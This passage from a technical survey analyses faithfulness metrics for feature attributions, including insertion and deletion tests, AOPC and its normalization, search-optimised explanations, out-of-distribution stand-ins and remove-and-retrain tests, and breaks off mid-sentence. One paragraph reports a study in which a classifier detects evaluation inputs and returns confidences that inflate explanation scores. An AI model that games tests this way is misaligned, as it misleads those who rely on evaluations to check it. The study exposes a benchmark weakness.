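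They also prove that, with more than three features, there are always two sets of features that no rule based on Shapley values can compare better than a coin toss in the worst case. Like the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this result doesn't show how often the problem arises in trained models, but the paper's experiments on decision trees give some indication. The experiments compared the Shapley value with nine variants that weight small and large sets differently, on nine tabular datasets. The variant with the best insertion score often did not have the best deletion score. A ranking optimised directly for the task clearly beat all the variants on insertion and was competitive on deletion.

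### Random rankings and the straight line

In regression, the model's output at the baseline may be far from zero, so the raw area under a curve is hard to interpret. Hama and colleagues instead measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its two ends. They count area above the line as positive for insertion and area below it as positive for deletion, so a higher value is better in both tests.

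The straight line is the right standard for an uninformative ranking only if interactions are absent or cancel out. In a random order of n features, each feature has an average position of (n + 1)/2, halfway along, so the separate effects arrive at an even rate on average and produce the straight line. The later member of a given pair has an average position of 2(n + 1)/3, two-thirds of the way along. A positive interaction therefore arrives late and pulls the average curve below the line, while a negative interaction pushes it above. Larger groups are completed even later.

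In the three-feature example, the area under the line is 9, while the six possible rankings have insertion areas of 11, 11.5, 10, 9.5, 9.5 and 8.5, which average 10. A random ranking scores 1 above the line on average, even though it contains no information about the model. In an OR model with two features, every ranking scores above the line. Testers should compare explanations with actual random rankings, as DeYoung and colleagues do, because the same interactions affect those rankings too.

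Adding the insertion and deletion results also solves the problem. Random rankings produce the same average curve in both tests, but area above the line counts for a ranking in the insertion test and against it in the deletion test, so the two cancel. Hama and colleagues prove that the sum averages exactly zero over random rankings, whatever interactions the model has.

### Log-odds and probabilities

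Many classifiers compute a total, such as the log-odds, and then convert it into a probability between 0 and 1. The conversion flattens out near both ends, so effects that are additive in log-odds can interact when the tester measures probabilities. Suppose two features each add 2 to the log-odds. There is no interaction on that scale, but in probability the result depends on where the baseline is:

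| Baseline log-odds | Probability with neither feature | With one | With both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |

With a baseline of 0, removing one feature lowers the probability by 0.10 and removing both lowers it by 0.48, so the features look redundant. With a baseline of −4, they look like a conjunction. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that when a model is additive in log-odds, a feature's Shapley value in log-odds depends only on that feature's own value and its average. In probability, it also depends on the values of the other features. If Zhou and Shah's score was a probability, as is usual for these metrics, some of the interactions in their results may come from measuring in probability instead of log-odds.

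Ranked tests are robust to this kind of interaction. Hama and colleagues prove that if a model is an increasing function of an additive model, the Shapley ranking still has the largest possible insertion area. The result covers logistic regression and Naive Bayes, whether the tester measures probabilities or log-odds.

Whatever other features are present, adding a feature with a larger amount gives a larger total, and so a larger score, than adding one with a smaller amount. Averaging over all orders preserves this, so the Shapley values rank the features by their amounts. If a ranking puts a smaller amount immediately before a larger one, swapping the two raises the curve at the point where the first of the pair has been added but the second has not, and leaves every other point unchanged. Repeating such swaps leads to the Shapley ranking. By the same argument, this ranking is also best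 for deletion. If the function is smooth, Integrated Gradients gives the same order.

This guarantee covers the best ranking, but not comparisons between two imperfect ones. Suppose three features add 3, 2 and 1.5 to the log-odds, starting from a baseline of 0. One explanation swaps the top two features and another swaps the bottom two. Averaged over three removals, the falls are:

| Ranking by amount | Average fall in log-odds | Average fall in probability |
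|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1.5 (correct) | 4.83 | 0.24 |
| 2, 3, 1.5 | 4.50 | 0.23 |
| 3, 1.5, 2 | 4.67 | 0.21 |

The correct ranking scores best on both scales, but the order of the other two depends on the scale. The full input has a probability of 0.998, so removing any one feature first hardly changes the probability. The second removal changes it much more, and by then the ranking that swapped the top two features has removed 5 points of log-odds, compared with 4.5 for the other incorrect ranking. Real comparisons are usually between imperfect rankings, so testers should say which scale they used and check whether the order of the methods depends on it.

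Hama and colleagues think probabilities may be easier to interpret, which is a reasonable argument for reporting them. But in a test that compares amounts, such as infidelity, using log-odds avoids interactions that come only from converting them to probabilities.

### House prices and particle collisions

Hama and colleagues tried the tests on two neural networks trained for regression. They compared six explanation methods, including Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They replaced the features of one real example with those of another instead of using an artificial baseline.

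The first network predicted house prices in Bangalore from 38 features, nearly all of them binary. For each of 391 houses, they chose a similar house that differed in at least 12 features and had a very different predicted price. The areas are in units of ten million rupees:

| Ranking | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 |
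| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 |
| Input × gradient | 0.206 | 0.185 |
| Random | −0.020 | −0.023 |
| Gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 |

The plain gradient did worse than chance, possibly because it takes no account of the house supplying the replacement values.

The second network predicted the combined mass of two electrons from 16 measurements of a collision at CERN, the European physics laboratory. With so few features, Hama and colleagues could compute the Shapley values exactly, using all 65,536 subsets. They tested 2,000 collisions with three kinds of replacement values: those of a similar collision with a very different prediction, those of a collision chosen at random, and the averages of all the features. The areas are in GeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass:

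| Replacement values | Shapley, insertion | Shapley, deletion | Random, insertion | Random, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar collision | 18.5 | 16.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Random collision | 30.4 | 11.8 | 3.8 | −3.8 |
| Averages | 23.5 | 7.6 | 4.2 | −4.3 |

Shapley rankings beat the other five methods in all six comparisons, and Integrated Gradients was usually close behind with much less computation. So Shapley values did well in practice despite the three-feature counterexample. But none of the other five methods searched for the best ranking, unlike the method that beat SHAP in Zhou and Shah's experiment, so these results don't show that Shapley rankings are close to the best possible.

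The random rankings show the effect of interactions clearly. With a random collision or the averages as replacements, they gave results about 4 GeV above zero on insertion and about 4 GeV below zero on deletion, which nearly cancelled, as the theory predicts. With similar collisions as replacements, both results were close to zero. Features may still have interacted in those pairs, because positive and negative interactions can offset each other.

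Insertion and deletion also disagreed about individual collisions. For an additive model, the two areas between the curve and the line would be equal for every pair of examples, so their correlation would be 1. For the Shapley rankings, the correlation was 0.82 when collisions were paired with similar ones, 0.59 when they were paired with averages, and −0.28 when they were paired with random ones. With random pairs, explanations that scored better on insertion tended to score worse on deletion. Hama and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests partly to the network's range of outputs, since it never predicted a negative mass but could predict very large ones. The pair with the largest gap had an insertion area of more than 150 GeV and a deletion area near zero, because the network's prediction was extreme for a mixture of two collisions that resembled neither.

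## Comparing scores between models

Researchers also use removal tests to compare models, for example to show that a new training method makes a classifier easier to explain. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC between models. They argue that these comparisons can mislead because the highest and lowest scores a feature ranking can get differ from model to model. An AOPC of 0.25 is nearly perfect if the highest possible score is 0.3, but poor if the highest is 0.8.

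### Additive models with different limits

Their first two examples are additive models with four features, all present, and a baseline of zeros:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1, and their coefficients are the exact attributions. AOPC here is the average drop in output after removing one, two, three and four features, starting with the highest-ranked for comprehensiveness and the lowest-ranked for sufficiency.

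| Model | Order of removal | Falls | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | From the top: 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 0.75 |
| f₁ | From the bottom: 3, 1, 2, 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1 | 0.50 |
| f₂ | From the top: 3, 4, 2, 1 | 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.90 |
| f₂ | From the bottom: 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 0.35 |

Both explanations are exact, but the explanation of f₂ scores better on both metrics because f₂ gets most of its output from one feature, while f₁ spreads it over several. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be a good quality in a model, but they think it should be measured separately from faithfulness.

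In an additive model, reversing the removal order offsets the gain from removing a feature early with an equal loss from removing it late. The highest and lowest scores are therefore equally far from a midpoint, which is (n + 1)/(2n) times the total fall for n features, or 0.625 for both models here. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is wider when contributions are more uneven. It is 0.25 for f₁ and 0.55 for f₂. If all four features contributed equally, every order would score 0.625.

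### How interactions move the range

The other two examples combine the features in pairs:

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄)

These models have no exact attributions, so Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal and recorded the highest and lowest scores. These orders produce them:

| Model | Limit | Order of removal | Falls | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
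| OR | Highest | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1 | 0.600 |
| OR | Lowest | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0.3, 1 | 0.325 |
| AND | Highest | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.925 |
| AND | Lowest | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.3, 0.3, 1, 1 | 0.650 |

In the OR model, the most damaging order removes the heavier pair first, and the least damaging order starts by removing one feature from each pair, which leaves the output unchanged. In the AND model, the most damaging order starts by removing one feature from each pair, because this breaks both pairs.

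Both ranges are 0.275 wide, but they do not overlap. The worst possible ranking for the AND model has a higher comprehensiveness (0.65) than the best possible ranking for the OR model (0.60). On sufficiency, where lower is better, every ranking for the OR model scores better than every ranking for the AND model. Comparing the two models by AOPC would therefore reveal how they combine their features but nothing about the explanations.

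The spread of contributions changes the width of the range, while interactions can also move its midpoint. If the midpoint differs from (n + 1)/2n times the total fall, the model is not additive, but a non-additive model can also match this value because interactions can cancel.

### Rescaling the score

Edin and colleagues propose a remedy called Normalized AOPC. For each model and input, the tester searches for the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can produce, then calculates where the explanation's score lies between them:

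normalized AOPC = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The best value is 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, and the exact attributions for f₁ and f₂ now get these values. The formula used here comes from the algorithm in Edin and colleagues' paper. The paper also contains an equation that subtracts the highest score in the numerator, which would put every result between −1 and 0.

Searching for the most damaging order of deletion takes the most computation. Trying every order is possible only for short inputs, since twelve features already have 479 million orders. An exact search needs fewer model runs than that, because the output depends on which features are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. Twelve features have only 4,096 subsets, so the tester can run the model once on each and work out the most damaging order from the stored scores. The number of subsets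 still doubles with every added feature. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, prove that finding the most damaging order is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds an order one feature at a time. At each step it tries every remaining feature as the next to remove, then keeps only the B partial orders with the best totals. One search is for the highest score and another is for the lowest, and together they need about B × n² runs of the model for n features. With a beam of 5 and 100 features, that is 50,000 runs, which took about a minute on one data-centre GPU for BERT (110 million parameters). An input of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The tester can reuse these upper and lower limits for every explanation method.

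A beam that is too narrow can miss the true limits. In the OR model, removing any single feature has no effect, so all four choices tie at the first step. A beam of 2 might keep only the orders that start with x₃ or x₄, and the search would then find a highest score of 0.4 instead of 0.6. An explanation that ranks x₁ and x₂ first would get a normalized comprehensiveness of 3.7. Any result outside 0 to 1 is a sign that the search missed a limit, but a result inside that range doesn't prove that the limits are right. Edin and colleagues start with a beam of 1 and keep doubling it until two doublings in a row barely change the limits.

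### Results for twelve language models

The experiments used twelve publicly available classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. Each was trained on one of five datasets: Yelp, IMDB and SST-2 for sentiment, AG-News for news topics, and SNLI for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The eight explanation methods included LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network's layers.

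Edin and colleagues found the limits of AOPC by exhaustive search on 339 Yelp reviews of at most twelve words. The highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. They then used beam search on samples of longer texts and measured how much rescaling changed the rankings, using Kendall's rank correlation. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they disagree on half of the pairs.

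| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.47 means that about a quarter of model pairs switched order. Rescaling changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods in every case except sufficiency on SNLI, where the order of the models didn't change. SNLI and AG-News had only three models each, so their model correlations are based on very few comparisons.

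For a single output, rescaling can't change the ranking of explanations, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. Rankings based on averages over many inputs can change, since an input with a narrow range gets more weight after rescaling. Edin and colleagues conclude that comparisons of methods on one model don't need normalization, but say they tested too few models and tasks to be sure. The correlation of 0.81 on SNLI supports that caution, since it means that about one pair of methods in ten changed places.

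Rescaling also mattered more for short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that models ignore most words in a long text, which pushes all the limits towards 0 and 1. Similarly, adding 96 features that have no effect to the additive examples raises the comprehensiveness of the exact attributions from 0.75 to 0.990 for f₁ and from 0.90 to 0.996 for f₂, so the gap between them almost disappears.

For most datasets a beam of 5 was enough, but AG-News needed a beam of 1,000. At that width, a text of 37 words, the median length there, takes about 1.4 million runs of the model. Text length does not explain the wider beam, since the Yelp reviews were longer. Edin and colleagues speculate that several words must go together before their effect appears, so a narrow beam discards the right combination too early, as in the OR example, but they say this needs further research. Wang and Wang point out that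 greedy search, which is a beam of 1, already finds the best order when contributions are additive. A classifier whose limits keep changing as the beam widens must therefore have interactions of some kind, though not necessarily the kind Edin and colleagues suspect.

A paper that reports normalized scores may not have rescaled them, so this is worth checking. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports "NAOPC" scores for six language models and cites Edin and colleagues for the metric, but describes it as the average drop across deletion steps, which is ordinary AOPC.

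### What rescaling leaves unsolved

Rescaling gives all models the same endpoints, but a ranking of single features still can't express an interaction. Like the two-feature gates, the OR and AND models here share the same Shapley values, 0.35 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 for x₃ and x₄, but their normalized scores differ:

| Ranking | OR, comprehensiveness | OR, sufficiency | AND, comprehensiveness | AND, sufficiency |
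|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (Shapley) | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random, on average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

No ranking gets the best value on both metrics in either model. In the OR model, the ranking 2, 4, 3, 1 has the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness.

Rescaling also doesn't correct the effect of interactions on random rankings. After rescaling, random rankings score 0.5 on average in an additive model, but 0.33 in the OR model and 0.67 in the AND model. A normalized comprehensiveness of 0.6 is therefore better than chance in the OR model and worse than chance in the AND model, so testers still need to compare scores with those of random rankings.

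In one of the main results, DecompX had a normalized comprehensiveness on Yelp of 0.75 for the BERT model trained on IMDB but only 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may be poorly suited to explanation methods that assume features are independent. But if words are often redundant for RoBERTa, random rankings would also score low, and part of the gap would come from the metric's scale.

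Normalization fails when all orders give the same score, because the formula divides zero by zero. This happens with the two-feature AND and OR models, an additive model whose features contribute equally, and any product of features when the baseline is zero. If the range is very narrow but nonzero, normalization turns small differences in the score into large ones.

Rescaling also doesn't protect against a model built to score well. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a detector to a film-review classifier to recognise whether an input was a whole review, only the highlighted words, or a review without them. Whole reviews went to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations stayed the same. For the other two kinds of input, the system returned whatever confidence would improve the metrics. Comprehensiveness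 rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based highlights and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen ones, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved on the original classifier. A score of 0.89 is close to the highest possible, so it would probably still look excellent after rescaling.

### Optimising the metric directly

The feature order that sets the highest score in Normalized AOPC is itself an explanation, since it ranks the features. Zhou and Shah had already asked why anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality would use LIME or SHAP instead of searching for the explanation that scores best. Beam search can be used for this because each metric is a sum over steps, so partial rankings can be scored. Edin and colleagues took the search they use in Normalized AOPC from this work.

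Zhou and Shah searched for the explanations with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, on sentences averaging 19 words. As the previous section showed, the explanations they found beat all the standard methods on both metrics. Even with a beam of 1, the search beat LIME, and it took 0.38 seconds per sentence compared with LIME's 4.75. Wang and Wang did the same for images divided into 49 patches, using simulated annealing, which improves the order of the patches by repeatedly swapping two of them. On a standard image classifier, their combined score for the two directions of removal was 31.7, compared with 16.2 for the best of eight existing methods.

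The usual objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that searches that optimise a measure find the removals that change the prediction most, whereas an explanation should reflect how the model behaves. A search might rank a word highly because removing it from one odd sentence fragment happens to confuse the model.

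Zhou and Shah tested this partly by scoring the searched explanations on metrics that the search had not optimised. Removing words in the searched order changed the predicted class after 25.2% of the words on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME, the next best. Removing only the top word changed the class in 25.0% of cases, close to the 26.4% for occlusion, which is optimal on this test by construction. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because these metrics also delete words and could reward the same odd fragments.

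They also added random noise to the rankings, reasoning that a ranking that relied on a few lucky fragments would lose its advantage once the order changed. The explanations found by search got worse slightly faster than the others on some metrics, but still had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency under heavy noise.

The most independent test used planted rules. Zhou and Shah randomised the labels and inserted or replaced words so that only these words predicted the label, then measured the share of them that each explanation ranked at the top:

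| Planted rule | Searched | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Sentences, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Sentences, positive class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The search did best when only the positive class had an inserted sentence, because deleting that sentence turns the input into a typical example of the other class. When both classes had planted words, deleting them didn't have this effect, and LIME or SHAP did slightly better than the search. So optimising the metric did not produce bad explanations in these experiments, but the search's large lead on the metric didn't come with a similar lead in finding the words that mattered.

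Wang and Wang's image results further support the objection. Orders optimised for removing the most important patches first did very badly in the reverse test, which removes the least important first, while orders optimised for the reverse test did well in both. Wang and Wang attribute this to altered images that look unlike the training data, and recommend using the reverse test or a combination of the two. But the four-feature AND model has the same asymmetry without any unusual inputs. Sufficiency ranges from 0.65 to 0.925 across rankings, and every ranking with the best comprehensiveness (0.925) has a sufficiency of at least 0.825. Every ranking with the best sufficiency has a comprehensiveness of 0.85. The asymmetry is reversed in the OR model, so it would be a mistake to prefer the reverse test in general.

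Even where the search works well, it only ranks the features. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that it can't show whether one feature matters slightly more or far more than the next, so it gives no amounts to compare with measured changes.

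## Telling interactions apart from other causes of a low score

Wang and Wang blamed unnatural images for the asymmetry between their two removal tests, but an AND model produces the same asymmetry without any unnatural inputs. Such disputes are common because a low score has several possible causes. The attribution may be bad, or the features may interact. Removing a feature may create an input unlike anything in the training data. The data may also contain the same information twice, which matters when a test retrains the model. Each cause has its own sign and check:

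| Cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad attribution | Another explanation of the same output scores much better | Search for the best ranking, or fit the least-squares attribution |
| Interaction | Even the best attribution leaves large errors | Compute v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none) for the features in question |
| Unnatural input | Removing random features does as much damage as removing the top-ranked ones | Repeat the test with other stand-ins, and compare v(none) between models trained with different random seeds |
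| Redundancy in the data | The original model's score falls, but a retrained model's accuracy does not | Look for features that predict each other, and remove them together |

A bad attribution is the easiest cause to identify. The metric tests all attributions for an output on the same model with the same removals, so if a search or regression finds one that scores much better, the original attribution was at fault, at least for the claim that the metric tests. If even the best attribution scores poorly, the low score has another cause. The other three causes are harder to separate because they can look alike.

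### Inputs unlike the training data

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example. A BERT-based classifier rates the sentiment of single words, and the tester removes a word by replacing it with BERT's mask token, which marks a hidden word. The altered input is always a lone mask token. The sentiment data contained no such input, so the classifier's score for it depends largely on the starting weights and training settings. Every attribution that uses this score depends on them too.

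Hase and colleagues object to unnatural inputs because people expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from data, when part of it may describe chance effects of training. They think the usual objection, that nobody can tell whether the score fell because of lost information or because the input was strange, is too weak. For a fixed model, they see no ambiguity, since replacing the features changed the prediction.

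Their argument suggests the seed check in the table. If models trained with different seeds agree on complete inputs but disagree on the empty one, v(none) depends largely on the random seed. Partly masked inputs are less suitable for this check because the models may also disagree on them from having learned to rely on different features.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a given family of input changes within a stated tolerance, and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. Under this definition, even a high score on a word-masking test cannot establish faithfulness for an ordinary classifier, because the classifier was not trained on masked inputs.

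A study of breast scans shows how much the stand-in can matter. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a transformer to sort MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They then removed image patches in ranked order. Three of their stand-ins gave a patch a fixed brightness, while the fourth, attention masking, prevented the network from using the patch at all. These are the average confidences during deletion, where lower is better:

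| Ranking | Black | Image's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

No method clearly beat a random ranking when removed patches were replaced with black, but the best two beat it by a wide margin under attention masking. A tester who used only black patches would therefore have wrongly dismissed all the explanations. The top two methods' scores barely changed between the two ways of removing patches, while the damage from random removal changed a great deal. The black patches were ten standard deviations below the average brightness, darker than anything in the test scans. With them, the model's confidence during random removal averaged about one third, roughly what guessing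 among three classes would give.

The top two methods also swapped places between stand-ins, but the differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to choose a better replacement for the removed words. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign of more natural inputs. Attention masking and the mask token did best. On film-review sentences, replacing word vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did.

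Filling the gaps with plausible words produces the most natural sentences, but averaging the predictions on those sentences was often more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. A plausible word can be evidence for the wrong class, so accuracy may be an imperfect measure of how natural the inputs are.

Another remedy is to remove words only partially. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* introduces soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for this purpose. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Soft comprehensiveness sets each number to zero with a probability equal to the word's attribution, which must lie between 0 and 1. Soft sufficiency keeps each number with that probability. With "total fall" for the fall when every number is zero, the two metrics are

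soft comprehensiveness = fall / total fall

soft sufficiency = 1 − fall / total fall

A rise in the score counts as a fall of zero, and higher is better on both metrics. Across five explanation methods and four datasets, soft comprehensiveness rated real explanations above random ones 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the soft version did so 46.2% of the time and the ordinary version 34.9%.

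The improvement is consistent, but three of these four figures are below one half. Chan and colleagues had measured about 76% and 74% for the standard metrics. Ties may explain part of the gap, since treating every rise as zero produces ties and a tie doesn't count as a success. This remedy makes the inputs less strange, but they are still unnatural because ordinary training data doesn't contain partly zeroed word vectors.

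The third remedy is to change how the model is trained. For every input in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered test accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. On masked inputs, accuracy improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between stand-ins almost disappeared.

The faithfulness scores changed too. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points. On SNLI, the best of many random explanations worsened in sufficiency from −1.5 to 15.4, while Integrated Gradients improved from 43.8 to 32.9. Hase and colleagues suggest that the high scores on ordinary models were partly artificial, because strange inputs make it easier to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

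However, retraining produces a different model, so the new scores are weak evidence about the one already in use. Retraining may also change how the model combines features. It rewards the model for reaching the right answer from any small sample of words, which encourages the kind of redundancy found in an OR model. This redundancy could cause some of the fall in comprehensiveness.

### Why OR stays OR

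None of these remedies removes an interaction. Suppose a review consists of the sentences "I loved it" and "A wonderful film", and the model gives a score of 1 if either is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting one sentence leaves an ordinary review, so the stand-in is perfect, but the score doesn't fall and the interaction is still −1. These scores are correct, so training on masked inputs would only make the model give them more reliably.

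Partial masking reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it. With the attribution (0.5, 0.5) and features that are single numbers, soft comprehensiveness removes neither feature a quarter of the time, one feature half the time and both a quarter of the time. The average fall is 0.5 for the additive model, 0.75 for AND and 0.25 for OR. Removing exactly one feature gives falls of 0.5, 1 and 0, respectively, so the soft version halves the gap between each gate and the additive model.

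Unnatural inputs can also create an apparent interaction. If a model adds 0.5 for each feature present but gives the fully masked input 0.7 instead of 0, the formula yields 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.7. A tester should therefore recalculate a suspected interaction with another stand-in. A different result doesn't prove that the interaction was an artefact, because a real interaction can also depend on the baseline, as in the x₁·x₂ example.

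### Removing features and retraining

Retraining tests deal with unnatural inputs by training a new model on them. The best known is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The tester computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method.

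One experiment illustrates the argument for retraining. A standard classifier had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so the images still contained most of the information needed for the task.

They then tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three image datasets, training five networks for each setting. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, all did worse than random rankings at every fraction of pixels removed. Only the SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad variants clearly beat random rankings. Both combine the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the heatmap values, while VarGrad takes the variance of the values themselves.

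These results don't show that the popular methods misdescribed the original network, because the retrained network's accuracy depends on how well the remaining pixels predict the label, whether or not the original network used them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is removed. They expected tests at several levels of removal to show this redundancy as a sudden drop in accuracy.

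### Redundancy in the data and in the model

Suppose a table has two identical columns of zeros and ones, x₁ and x₂, and the label equals both. A model that outputs x₁ is always right, and its correct attribution at the input (1, 1) is (1, 0). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, matching the attribution. But if the tester deletes x₁ and retrains, as in ROAR, the new model uses x₂ and is still always right, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible result.

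The redundancy here is in the data. Whether the model is also redundant is a separate question, and retraining cannot answer it:

| Model | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Interaction | Fall without x₁ | Accuracy after retraining without x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 100% |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 100% |

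All four models give the same outputs on the data because the two columns always match. The models differ only on inputs with one column on and the other off, which never occur in the data. A stand-in that produces only natural inputs would hide this difference. If the tester averages over the values that a missing column takes given the other, v(1), v(2) and v(12) are all 1 for every model. Half the rows contain ones, so v(none) is 0.5, and even the additive models appear to have an interaction of −0.5. The tester has to use unnatural inputs here to find out how the model combines its features.

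ROAR can even give a wrong attribution a better score than the correct one. This can happen if the data has a third column of random noise and the tester removes two of the three columns. For the model x₁, the incorrect attribution (0.5, 0.5, 0) leads the tester to remove both copies, which reduces accuracy to chance. The correct attribution (1, 0, 0) leaves the unused copy tied with the noise. If the tester breaks ties at random, the copy survives half the time, and in those cases accuracy stays at 100%.

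Retraining doesn't reveal the sign of an interaction either. If the label is the AND of two independent columns, each on half the time, the best possible accuracy is 100% with both columns and 75% with one or neither. The accuracies are the same if the label is the OR of the two columns.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly identical, so the shape of the removed area affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed random pixels and 28% when they removed a random rectangle, although neither choice uses information about the model. Blurring heatmaps improved their scores in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant that Rong and colleagues designed to reduce such distortions.

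Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the model. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful families of methods tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Part of that success may come from the shape of the removed areas.

### Negative scores and keeping the top features

Cai and colleagues trace ROAR's poor results to its implicit assumption that almost no useful information should remain once the top-ranked features are removed. ROAR therefore tests whether the explanation found every feature relevant to the task. But an attribution describes what a model uses, and a model doesn't have to use all the relevant information in its data.

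They also identify a "sign issue". ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features with negative scores stay in the images. These features may still be informative as evidence for another class. Suppose a shape appears in 30 of 100 images of kites and 70 of 100 images of parachutes, and counts as evidence for parachutes. Its score is positive for the parachute images, so ROAR removes it there, but negative for the kite images, where it stays. Before removal, only 30% of the images with the shape showed kites. Afterwards all of them do, so a retrained network can use the shape to recognise kites.

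A feature can get a negative attribution for a class that it supports. If it adds 1 to the network's raw score for "kite" but 2 to the raw score for every other class, the probability of "kite" falls. The feature's attribution will be negative for the probability but positive for the raw score.

Their main remedy is to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain. A good explanation should then preserve accuracy. They also tried fine-tuning, which continues the training of the original network instead of starting again. In the most restricted version, only the final classification layer can change. This version used 10% of the training examples and ran about 100 times faster than full retraining. With 90% of the pixels removed, the accuracies were:

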